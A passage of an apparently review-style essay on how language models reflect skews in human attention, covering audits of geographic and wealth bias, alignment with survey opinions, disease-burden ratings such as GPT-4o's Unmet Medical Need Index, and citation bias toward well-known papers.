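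The underlying association can remain even when a model's score is low. GPT-4 Turbo's stated ratings of morality had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival, but the correlation was 0.55 when the researchers calculated the ratings from the probabilities behind its answers. The differences between places were small but still followed wealth.

For *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) collected about 300,000 travel recommendations and stories from five models. They measured how distinctive each answer was by checking how rarely its words appeared in answers about other places. Travel advice for sub-Saharan Africa was about 40 per cent less distinctive than advice for North America. Stories set in sub-Saharan Africa also depicted hardship more often (47 per cent against 20 per cent).

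The distinctiveness of travel advice correlated more strongly with how often The Pile, a public collection of training text, mentions a country (0.45 to 0.53, depending on the model) than with the country's income per head (0.27 to 0.39). Hardship correlated more strongly with income (−0.38 to −0.54) than with mentions (−0.13 to −0.20). Models may write vaguely about a country because they were trained on little text about it, whereas they emphasize hardship more when the country is poorer, and some of that emphasis is realistic. The correlations were much the same for the larger Llama and Mistral models in the test as for the smaller ones.

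Naming a user's country in the prompt can lead a model to mention places it would otherwise leave out. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models general requests along with a user profile that named one of 193 countries. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the country in 0.04 per cent of answers without the profile and 22 per cent with it. When the profile named Kiribati and the request was for a metaphor about time, a Qwen model compared time to the tide there instead of the usual river. The models' rate of mentioning a user's country was not significantly linked to its income per head. But Col and Chan counted only mentions, so an answer that included a local name might still be thin or stereotyped.

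### The Silicon Gaze

In January 2026, Kerche, Zook and Graham published *The silicon gaze*, a far larger audit of ratings. Between March and May 2025, they sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. Each question required the model to choose between two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The 311 comparisons ranged from the quality of bread to the intelligence of the people. The places included 197 countries, states in the US and Brazil, cities in the US and UK, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro.

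The researchers asked about every pair in both orders. A place gained a point if the model picked it both times and lost a point if the model rejected it both times, so a country could score anything from −196 to 196. On their map of where the model ranked people as smarter, every high-income country is in the top category, most African countries are in the lowest, and Chad is last. Within Brazil, São Paulo and the Federal District rank far above Amazonas and Maranhão, in the poorer north. In the three cities, the model tended to say people were more beautiful in whiter and richer neighbourhoods.

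Kerche and colleagues sort the results into five types of bias, which they say overlap:

| Type | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Text that is easy to collect, mostly in English, dominates training | France ranks first for "artsy" people and much of Africa ranks low |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries rank high for "smarter" people |
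| Averaging | The model reduces many sources to one common impression | Iran ranks first for poetry |
| Trope | The model repeats familiar stereotypes | Costa Rica ranks first for "vibes" |
| Proxy | Something measurable stands in for a vague quality | The US and Israel, with their many start-ups, rank high for entrepreneurial spirit |

The table gives plausible explanations, which Kerche and colleagues acknowledge they did not test statistically. The explanations are also hard to disprove. The researchers use a shortage of text to explain both why Western Sahara comes last for musicians and why Nigeria does well, since a few famous artists can dominate a small amount of text. Counts from this model's training text could help decide between such explanations, but that text is not public.

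The maps show the direction of the model's preferences but exaggerate their strength. The researchers set the temperature to 0.1, at which a model that favoured Germany 60 to 40 would pick it 98 per cent of the time. A ranking built from such picks looks the same whether the preference is slight or overwhelming, so GPT-4 Turbo's morality ratings could have produced a stark map even though they were nearly uniform.

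Some of the questions also have factual answers. Countries differ in safety and political stability, so a ranking that follows income may be partly right on those questions, but no ranking for "smellier people" could be. Kerche and colleagues deliberately mixed both kinds of question and warn against reading any ranking as correct or incorrect. As a result, the audit can't measure how much of a ranking reflects bias rather than fact.

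The audit cannot support the claim of amplification in Kerche and Graham's press release, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). To show amplification, the researchers would have had to ask people the same questions or compare the rankings with the model's training text, and they did neither.

Kerche and colleagues' main conclusion is that bias is intrinsic to generative AI and not a fault that developers can correct. Rich countries have done most of the world's recording and publishing for centuries, and models learn from that material. They still recommend licensing and digitising neglected local archives, reporting models' performance by region and giving auditors legal protection, but expect these steps to reduce harm at best.

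The argument is strong as an account of the text, but the researchers tested only one small model and compared it with the larger GPT-4o on a single question, which is too little evidence for a claim about all models. Their results also suggest that post-training can change some answers. About 16 per cent of the comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals, most often on insulting questions about ugliness or stupidity and least often on safety or political stability. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback caused this.

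### How much models differ

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ten models on 100 questions that give no reason to prefer either option. One question describes two equally talented football teams, one from Spain and one from India, and asks which will win. Each model's score is the share of its answers that name a region, multiplied by ten. Scores ranged from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5.

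The score measures how readily a model picks a side, regardless of which side it picks. A model that always chose at random between the two countries would get the maximum of 10, and so would one that always chose the poorer country. The test dates from July to September 2024 and used each question once per model. Still, it shows that models trained on broadly similar text can behave very differently, which would be surprising if the text alone determined their behavior.

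*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested which requester models favor when they can help only one. Five models played a professor who could send a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV to one of two people. Both had the same academic rank, but one came from the Global North (roughly, the richer countries of Europe and North America, with others such as Japan) and the other from the Global South. The study paired 32 Northern with 80 Southern countries and presented each pair in both orders, for about 307,000 prompts in all. It then estimated what each model would do if both countries had the same income per head.

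| Model | Chose the Southern requester | Estimate at equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models' choices closely tracked income, favoring requesters from poorer countries. If one Southern country was ten times as rich as another, its requesters had about a tenth the odds of being chosen. Requesters from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda won nearly every time, while those from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which the study counts as Southern, often lost. The two small models preferred Northern requesters regardless of income.

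AlDahoul and colleagues compare these results with an experiment in which human researchers were less likely to send paywalled articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German names. Gemma and Llama are closer to that human pattern, while the large models reverse it.

The preference appears only under scarcity. When the researchers showed the models one request at a time, every model approved all of them. The prompt's wording may also matter, because it asked the models to analyse both requesters and avoid an arbitrary choice, which could encourage reasoning about need. Claude refused to choose in 3 per cent of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory.

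### Correction, overcorrection or a rule about need

The results best fit the explanation that the models use a country's income as a sign of how much its researchers need help. If post-training had simply removed a bias, the large models would have treated two identical requests alike. If it had overcorrected, they would have favoured the Global South even between countries of equal income, but only Gemini leaned that way, and only slightly, while GPT-4o leaned towards the North.

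Whether that rule is fair is a matter of judgment. AlDahoul and colleagues call it a defensible way to break a tie, since the prompt offered no other difference. It is also crude, because the prompt gives the model only the country's name. The model would choose a well-funded laboratory in Nairobi over a struggling one in Lisbon.

The study also cannot show that post-training taught the rule, because the three models that follow it are larger and have had more safety training than the two that don't. Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model would help separate the effects of size and post-training.

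A model can also favour requesters in greater need yet rate people from poorer countries unfavourably. GPT-4o usually chose the Southern requester, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini ranked most of Africa lowest for intelligence. Both responses require the model to recognise which countries are poor, but whether it uses that information to justify helping people or to rate them poorly depends on the question. An audit that asks only one kind of question could therefore misrepresent the model.

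Audits still find regional gaps in models' knowledge. *ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can recall complete lists of facts, found that models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. The test's coverage is uneven, with 78 per cent of its content about North America. Models did as well on South America as on richer regions, so wealth can't be the whole explanation. *TiEBe* (2025), which has over 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, found large regional gaps in every model it tested. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that all its models were more accurate at checking statements from the Global North.

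This difference between preferences and knowledge is unsurprising. A few examples could teach a model to favour whoever has less, and it would then apply that rule to every country. But a model has to learn facts about Chad from text about Chad or look them up. Kerche and colleagues' pessimism is therefore more convincing for what models know about poor regions than for how they treat people from them.

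### Whose opinions models reflect

Audits of social groups face a similar problem, because most questions of opinion have no correct answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used survey responses as the standard. It took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans and compared the probability that a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it, overall and in 60 demographic groups.

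For each question, the measure of agreement was

agreement = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of options. *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement needed to turn one set of shares into the other, with each share multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. Suppose 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose the four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a model always gives the first. Then *W* is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, and the agreement is 0.67. If the model always gave the last option, the agreement would be 0.33.

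On most topics, the nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback generally agreed with the public less than base models did, and moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. OpenAI's base model davinci had an agreement score of 0.77 with both very conservative and very liberal people. The score for the later text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, was lower with both groups, but it fell further with very conservative people (to 0.66) than with very liberal people (to 0.71).

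This looks like the narrowing that other researchers have found after post-training. Text-davinci-003 gave over 99 per cent of its probability to approval of Joe Biden, and hardly any real group of voters would agree so strongly. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group improved the results modestly. All the models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

Poor agreement with a group isn't always a fault. As Santurkar and colleagues point out, nobody should want a model to match racist views, and no model can agree with both sides on abortion. But if a developer offers a model as a stand-in for survey respondents, as some now do, its answers need to match those of the people it stands in for.

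Andrés Abeliuk, Vanessa Gaete and Naim Bro had models predict the survey answers of people in Chile and the United States from their demographic details, according to El Ciudadano's *Study Shows AI Models Less Accurate in Predicting Public Opinion in Chile* (2026). The models were more accurate for Americans than for Chileans. In Chile, they made more errors about women, older people, religious people and those with less education. Abeliuk suggests that these groups have left less information in the training data, and that the disadvantages may add up for someone who belongs to several of them. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) had already made a similar comparison using public surveys from the two countries.

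Training data is only one possible reason for the gap. If opinions follow demographics more closely in the United States than in Chile, American answers will be easier to predict, even for a model that has learned equally well about both countries. The researchers would need to check how well a simple statistical formula, fitted to each country's own survey, predicts answers from the same demographic details.

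*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared synthetic answers with those from a representative Chilean survey and found a rough match overall, though it varied a great deal from question to question. Models can approximate the country as a whole and still misjudge particular groups. Older and religious people are the most consistent example, since models represented some of them poorly in both the 2023 American study and the 2026 Chilean one.

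### Animals as the limiting case

Unlike older people or Chileans, animals can't write, answer surveys or complain about how a model describes them, so everything a model learns about their interests comes from people. Researchers can't poll animals to get the kind of figures that Santurkar and colleagues used as their standard, and have to start from evidence of harm instead.

The travel-booking test by Brazilek and colleagues took this approach, and its results resemble those of the other audits in one respect. Models rarely mention Kiribati until a profile names it, and most of the booking agents did little to avoid harming animals until the employer mentioned them. Need was much easier to notice in the gatekeeping study because the person in need was one of the two requesters, whereas in the travel test the animals were part of the attraction. A model could follow a firm rule about helping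 whoever has less and still book the bullfight, because nothing in the request indicates that the rule covers the bull.

Since one sentence from an employer had a large effect, post-training could probably make models show regard for animals by default. That would depend on the people who write and rate the example answers. Developers can recruit raters who are from Chad or who are widowed to catch what others overlook. For animals, they would have to rely on human advocates and scientists, who disagree about which species can suffer and how much that suffering should count.

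## Tests of whether models rate issues by size or by how much they are discussed

When given a list of diseases and scoring criteria, language models can score the diseases by severity much as medical experts do. It is less clear whether they would put the biggest problems first if a user simply asked what matters most. No known study separates the effect of size from the effect of discussion on a model's ratings of causes of death, humanitarian crises, charities or world problems. The method is simple, though, and the same test can be run on people using data from 1978.

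### How people misjudge causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked two groups of people in Oregon how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. They also counted the deaths that the local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975. The table gives some results for the group that was told the figure for motor accidents, averaged as geometric means to limit the effect of a few extreme guesses.

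| Cause | Deaths a year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

People knew the rough order of the causes of death. On logarithmic scales, their average estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the true numbers in one group and 0.91 in the other. But the causes ranged from one death a year to 1.7 million, so anyone who knew that cancer kills more people than lightning could do fairly well. People often got closer comparisons wrong. They thought floods killed more Americans than asthma, which killed nine times as many, and they gave similar estimates for homicide and stroke, although stroke killed eleven times as many.

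People generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated certain causes, such as tornadoes and floods, compared with others that killed similar numbers. The number of deaths reported in newspapers predicted these errors better than any of the seven other measures tested. Psychologists use the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

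Warning people about the problem did not help. In one experiment, participants tried to improve earlier wrong answers about 19 pairs of causes. Some first read an explanation of how publicity and vividness distort such judgments. On average, 53.8 per cent of their answers were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52.4 per cent for participants who had not read it.

### How news and research compare with disease

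News coverage is still far out of proportion to deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 per cent of the deaths and 7 per cent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half the coverage. The three outlets differed little, despite their different political leanings. In method notes under the same title, Acisu (2025) reports similar results for over 200 US news sources.

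The most extreme figure is for terrorism, which received over 18,000 times as much coverage in the New York Times as its share of deaths would suggest. But this figure compares 16 deaths in the United States with coverage that includes terrorism in armed conflicts, which mostly take place elsewhere.

Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help sort 8.6 million medical research articles from 1999 to 2021 into 16 categories of disease. Their study in Nature Medicine, *Global distribution of research efforts*, compared each category's share of research with its share of the healthy years of life lost worldwide. Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases received more research than their share of lost years. Cardiovascular diseases, respiratory infections and disorders of mothers and newborns received less. Diseases that mainly affect the countries that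 do the most research tended to receive more than their share.

The mismatch between research and disease burden, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. The decline was almost identical when recalculated with the distribution of research fixed as it was in 1999, but it disappeared when the distribution of disease was fixed instead. The gap therefore narrowed because the burden of infectious diseases fell in the regions where they were concentrated, while researchers kept studying much the same things. Covid-19 was an exception, as the category that includes it rose from 3 per cent of research in 2019 to between 12 and 14 per cent over the next two years.

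*Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks* is more favourable, reporting that research has become more than twice as responsive to domestic disease burden since 1990. Both findings could be right, because research in each country may follow that country's diseases more closely while the world total remains skewed towards the countries that publish most. Zhou (2025), in *Use LLMs to understand whether disease research happens where it's most needed*, reports that responsiveness in low-income economies would be about 38 per cent lower without philanthropy.

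Human attention to an issue varies between kinds of writing, so a model has no single pattern to inherit. Cancer receives little news coverage relative to the deaths it causes but a lot of research relative to its burden. The amount of text about cancer in a model's training data therefore depends on the mix of newspapers, journals and other writing.

### How to separate size from discussion

A partial correlation removes the overlap between how large a problem is and how much people discuss it. It shows how closely a model's ratings follow discussion among problems of the same size. Let *d* be the correlation between ratings and discussion, *m* the correlation between ratings and magnitude, and *k* the correlation between discussion and magnitude. Then

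partial correlation with discussion = (*d* − *m* × *k*) / √((1 − *m*²) × (1 − *k*²))

Swapping *d* and *m* gives the partial correlation with magnitude.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's ratings of world problems have a correlation of 0.8 with discussion and 0.6 with magnitude, and that discussion and magnitude have a correlation of 0.5. The partial correlation with discussion, controlling for magnitude, is (0.8 − 0.3) / √(0.64 × 0.75), or 0.72. The partial correlation with magnitude, controlling for discussion, is (0.6 − 0.4) / √(0.36 × 0.75), or 0.38. The ratings are partly related to size but more strongly related to discussion, and the gap between the two is wider than the simple correlations suggest.

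The partial correlation with discussion measures the same relationship as *c* in the equation in the first section, but on a scale from −1 to 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate it for people. In the group shown in the table, estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with true deaths and 0.56 with deaths reported in the newspaper. The correlation between true deaths and newspaper deaths was 0.33. The partial correlations of estimates are therefore 0.90 with true deaths and 0.62 with newspaper deaths. For the other group, they are 0.92 and 0.61.

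People's estimates therefore followed the true numbers closely but also leaned towards whatever was in the news. The second figure is rough, since it rests on one local newspaper, which reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes studied. It is still a useful baseline, because a model whose estimates of the same kind had a partial correlation with discussion well below 0.6 would be less swayed by publicity than those people were.

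Researchers could run this test on an open model now. Mozafari and colleagues have shown how to count exposure in OLMo's training text, though they studied popularity, not importance. The test would need many problems, including some for which size and discussion differ widely, such as tornadoes and asthma. With 40 problems, a partial correlation of 0.38 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.62, which would leave the strength of the effect very uncertain.

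As with *c*, a poor measure of an issue's size could make discussion look more influential than it is. Terrorism can cause fear and start wars as well as kill people, so a model might rate it above a disease with the same death toll because of those other harms rather than because newspapers cover it more.

### GPT-4o's scores for 22,701 diseases

*Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape* (Sharp, Fragola and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can rate problems by something other than how well known they are. It describes the Unmet Medical Need Index, created for Every Cure, a nonprofit that looks for new uses for existing drugs and must decide which diseases to work on first. The index divides need into 11 criteria. GPT-4o scored all 22,701 diseases in a medical catalogue from 1 to 5 on each criterion, without searching for information, and the index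 is the weighted sum of those scores. The whole run took about an hour and cost about $120.

To check the scores, two experts independently rated 40 of the diseases, and a third helped settle their larger disagreements. The table shows the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the experts' for each criterion. A quality-adjusted life year is a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is.

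| Criterion | Weight | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year mortality | 1 | 0.845 |
| Quality-adjusted life years lost | 0.75 | 0.822 |
| How patients take the treatment | 0.5 | 0.737 |
| Side effects of treatment | 0.75 | 0.674 |
| How common the disease is | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| Cost to patients | 0.25 | 0.653 |
| Duration of illness | 0.5 | 0.440 |
| Reliability of supply | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| How often patients need treatment | 0.25 | 0.045 |
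| Whether treatment changes the disease's course | 1 | 0.037 |
| Regulatory barriers | 0.25 | −0.084 |

GPT-4o scored multiple system atrophy at 23.25 out of a possible 28.75, above the 18.50 it gave Parkinson's disease, a more familiar related condition with more treatments. This suggests it wasn't simply giving high scores to famous diseases. Its scores for obscure diseases also varied widely. Timothy syndrome, which often kills in childhood, ranked 959th, while Lown-Ganong-Levine syndrome, which is often harmless or manageable, ranked 21,935th, though each affects fewer than one person in a million. Low exposure evidently didn't stop the model from giving a severe disease a high score.

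These examples count against the simplest form of inheritance, in which a model treats whatever people discuss most as the most serious. But the researchers chose the examples as illustrations and did not count how often GPT-4o's training text mentions each disease, so the index can't show how much those mentions affect the scores in general. Researchers could test this by having an open model score the same catalogue and counting each disease's mentions in its training text.

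The 40-disease check also has weaknesses. The researchers revised the prompts about seven times on average, using 30 of the 40 diseases, and included those 30 in the correlations. They picked diseases to cover the full range of scores, from dermatitis to motor neurone disease, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. GPT-4o's scores had almost no correlation with the experts' on whether treatment changes the course of a disease, although this criterion has as much weight as mortality. GPT-4o agreed with the experts mainly on how severe a disease is, but a measure of unmet need must also reflect how little medicine can do about it.

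Comparing a model's ratings with experts' ratings can't reveal errors that both share, a problem Sharp and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". Their experts consulted journal articles and clinical guidelines, and models learn from similar writing. If doctors have long underestimated the pain a disease causes, the experts and GPT-4o could both rate it too low, and their agreement would make the rating look accurate.

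When the researchers asked GPT-4o about epilepsy-microcephaly-skeletal dysplasia syndrome, a rare disease, it also tended to return scores for epilepsy, a common one. This resembles the overshadowing that other researchers produced in training experiments. Such cases were infrequent, and the researchers reduced them by adding synonyms to the prompts, but it is hard to find them all among 22,701 diseases.

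### When a model has to find the figures itself

Telling a model which criteria to use may not be enough if it lacks good data. Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to distribute 1,000 blood lead tests for children among the neighbourhoods of each of three cities (Chicago, New York and Washington). The prompt told the models to consider the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of high blood lead levels and the share of residents with public health insurance, but it gave no figures, so the models had to find them.

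The researchers identified the three neighbourhoods with the highest risk in each city and checked how many appeared in each model's top three. ChatGPT 5 in its Deep Research mode found six of the nine, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found two. On average, the five combinations of model and mode tested found 46 per cent. None of them put West Englewood, one of Chicago's worst-affected neighbourhoods, in the top three. Three of the five put Hunts Point and Mott Haven in New York's top three, although lead exposure there has been very low compared with the highest-risk areas.

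Some of these disagreements may be reasonable, because the prompt did not say how much weight to give each criterion, while the researchers' own ranking gave a fixed weight to the rate of high lead levels. One disagreement in Washington is harder to justify. Gemini and one of the two Claude modes left a postal area out of their top three even though its lead rate was nearly twice that of any other there.

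Afane and colleagues report that the models often cited outdated figures and relied on articles that described neighbourhoods as vulnerable without giving data. A neighbourhood with a reputation for hardship could therefore receive more tests than its lead levels justify. The model would be inheriting that attention from documents it reads during the task rather than from its weights. The study doesn't establish that this happens, because the researchers did not count how much people had written about each neighbourhood.

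### What tests of availability bias measure

Several studies presented as tests of availability bias in language models do not measure the effect of exposure in training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them. Its availability test adds a recent example to the prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes. This measures how the model responds to something it has just read, not to something that appeared often in its training text.

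*CogBias*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), groups availability with other effects of salience, but tests that group by presenting two options and then swapping their order. The order affected between 30 and 66 per cent of choices, depending on the model. Sensitivity to order does not show whether a model overrates risks because newspapers report them, for example by judging that floods kill more people than asthma, when asthma kills more.

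A closer test would be to ask models the questions about causes of death that Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people. Their 1978 study is so well known that models may have learned its answers, along with its warnings that publicity distorts people's estimates. Researchers would therefore need to use recent death rates, preferably from several countries, and ask about causes that the original study did not include.

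### Open questions and guided ones

An open question such as "What matters most?" requires the model to think of candidates, choose a standard, recall how each candidate measures up and compare them. A guided question such as "Rank these diseases by deaths" supplies the candidates and the standard. A model may do well only on guided questions, because how much an issue is discussed has fewer ways to affect the answer. The model doesn't have to think of a rare disease that the user has already listed, and publicity is irrelevant to a ranking by deaths.

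The wording of a question also affects which kind of writing a model follows. An open question about the world's biggest problems resembles an opinion piece or a campaign website, while one about deaths from specific diseases resembles a textbook or a table of statistics.

Sharp and colleagues asked only guided questions. They named every disease, described every criterion and decided how much each criterion should count. Their results show that GPT-4o can give Timothy syndrome a high score, but not that it would mention the syndrome if a funder asked which diseases deserve more research.

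*WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* compares experts' priorities with those of language models, using a task closer to an open question. Ahn, Zhou and colleagues collected 157 research ideas, which 34 experts scored on five criteria, including equity and the potential to reduce disease. The top ideas concerned chronic diseases such as diabetes, interactions between herbs and drugs in older people, and mental health. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Grok 3 generated their own priorities, which also covered safety and effectiveness but placed more emphasis on research capacity, policy and health systems.

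The models may have repeated general recommendations common in policy reports, but the comparison can't confirm this. It also can't show whose priorities were better. The experts came from established academic networks and may have overlooked some problems themselves.

Two 2026 studies show how much the choice of standard matters even when the prompt already lists the candidates. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, capable models all ranked emergency patients well by urgency, yet a deployed tool still made unsafe decisions by default, largely because nobody had specified how to weigh errors such as making a very sick patient wait or rushing a healthy one into treatment. When prompts stated the priorities in ordinary language, capable models consistently changed their decisions to fit, though not always precisely.

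*FairFund-Bench* (2026) had models divide money among requests for aid. With a plain prompt about funding priority, the median model gave $165 more to people whose hardship had structural causes than to people who had caused their own. The gap was $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most, and $381 when it asked who was most deserving. The study did not vary how widely people discuss each kind of hardship, so it can't show whether publicity affected how models divided the money under the plain prompt.

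A model that reasons before it answers could turn an open question into a guided one by listing problems, choosing a measure and looking up the figures. But its list can leave out problems it rarely mentions, and the lead study suggests that looking things up can bring in other people's impressions along with the data. A fair test would therefore ask the same model both kinds of question and calculate the partial correlation with discussion for each. If the correlation was high for open questions and near zero for guided ones, the model would have learned how large the problems are but not used that knowledge to answer open questions.

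The people in the 1978 study also answered guided questions, and news coverage still swayed them. Models might do better on the same questions because their training text contains official death statistics that most people have never read. Even if they did, comparing models with people on open questions would require a separate human baseline.

### Importance depends on values

Any test of this kind, however well designed, depends on a judgment about what counts as large. The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) considers both the total burden of disease on a population and the burden of rare diseases that are severe for each patient. These two measures can rank diseases in opposite orders. Suppose one disease kills 90 per cent of its 1,000 patients and another kills 1 per cent of its 10 million. The rare disease is far deadlier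 for each patient, but it kills 900 people while the common one kills 100,000. The Unmet Medical Need Index puts much more weight on mortality among patients than on how common a disease is, which suits Every Cure's aims but would not suit every health ministry.

Rating world problems by size involves broader choices, such as whose interests to count. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from a career advice group, considers whether to count animals and future generations as well as people alive today. It compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1 per cent worse if only people alive now count, but vastly worse if everyone who might have been born later counts too. A model could therefore know every relevant fact and still have no single correct ranking of nuclear war, factory farming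 and malaria.

How much discussion should affect a model's ratings also depends on the question. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how neglected and how solvable they are as well as by size, because extra money or work may achieve more where few others are helping. A donor who accepts this reasoning has reason to rank a problem below another of the same size if it gets more attention and that attention has brought in money. A good answer to "Where should I give?" might then have a negative partial correlation with discussion, while a good answer to "Which problem is largest?" should have one near zero.

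Humanitarian agencies must choose whom to help first when they can't help everyone. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a simple model of how people allocate aid, cites a United Nations overview that lists 239 million people in need in 2026, a goal of reaching 135 million and a reduced plan for 87 million. The number in need can't determine which 87 million should come first. *AllotNet* argues that any rule written in code should reflect the judgment of many cultures, not just its writer's. Researchers who test for inherited neglect can similarly compare a model's ratings with several measures of an issue's size. If the ratings follow the amount of discussion more closely than any of these measures, the result depends much less on the researchers' own values.

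## Studies of what models cite and propose in science

Language models favour well-known papers even more than scientists do, and the research ideas they propose cover a narrower range than published ones. Science is a good place to test for inherited neglect because papers give their dates and authors, and list the earlier work those authors noticed. Researchers can therefore compare a model's choice with what a scientist chose in the same position. Citations are a better guide to what scientists noticed than to merit, since an important paper that nobody noticed has few citations, just as an unimportant one does.

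### Which papers models cite

In the broadest audit of citations, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing, and looked up nearly 70,000 of them in scholarly databases. About 58 per cent matched a real paper. The median citation count of these papers was between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in these fields.

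The comparison probably overstates the skew, because the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" works. A professor given the same request would also name famous papers, and Naser had no human answers for comparison. The confirmed references also exclude any that a model garbled, which is more likely with obscure papers. In both pairs of models from the same generation and family, the larger model's references had slightly fewer citations (1,036 against 1,132 for GPT-5, and 630 against 675 for Llama 4). This fits Smith and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models recall less prominent papers.

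Naser suggests trusting a reference only if several models give it. Of the references given by at least three models, 95.6 per cent were real, compared with 16.5 per cent of those given by only one. But this filter would also discard real papers that only one model gives, which are likely to be obscure.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, made a fairer comparison. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing, removed each sentence that contained a citation, and had six models write a replacement with the same number of references. The models received the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading and the paper's title. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the removed sentences.

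The models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors had chosen for the same purpose. The gap was much smaller when the sentence criticised or contrasted the cited work, and in those cases two models chose less-cited works than people did. The models also criticised less often, with contrasting citations making up 11 to 17 per cent of their total, compared with 19 per cent of the human total. Giving GPT-5.1 a web search tool barely changed its tone.

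Since people and models filled the same gaps, the comparison is good evidence that models exaggerate the human preference for famous work, at least in one field. Some of the difference may come from models failing to recall obscure papers accurately. The researchers could trace 87 per cent of the authors' references but only 40 to 82 per cent of the models', and the models' untraced references may include garbled versions of such papers.

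The models did not copy the human habit of citing oneself and one's collaborators. Authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 per cent of cases, while the models suggested work by the paper's authors or their direct collaborators in less than 2 per cent. A likely reason is that authors share a preference for well-known work but have different collaborators, so their personal preferences cancel out in training, as different chess players' blunders did.

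Search tools can also skew what models cite. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) describes simulations in which models acted as authors and chose references from a list of recommended papers. Recommending papers at random reduced the concentration of citations on a few papers more than hiding citation counts did, so the selection of recommended papers affected this concentration more than the models' tendency to pick highly cited ones.

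### Gender and country of authors

Models can favour famous papers without adding a further skew in who wrote them. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, asked three models to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI, and compared the answers with lists based on citation counts and expert judgment. The models named a slightly higher share of scholars from developing countries than those lists did, though the difference could be due to chance. The share of men was almost identical, so the models reproduced a strong skew towards men without adding to it. The evidence is thin because the models were unreliable at this kind of task. When they recommended papers instead of people, at most 20 per cent of their suggestions counted as correct.

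*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that put invented male or female names on real papers and asked four models to pick the ten most relevant to a given article from lists of 20 to 48. GPT-4o picked papers with male names more often than their share of the list warranted whenever the numbers of male and female names were unequal. In longer lists where male names were the majority, three of the four models favoured them. No model showed a bias when the numbers were equal, but real reference lists are rarely balanced. Each paper appeared under both kinds of name, so differences in quality cannot explain the result.

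### What scientists thought of models' hypotheses

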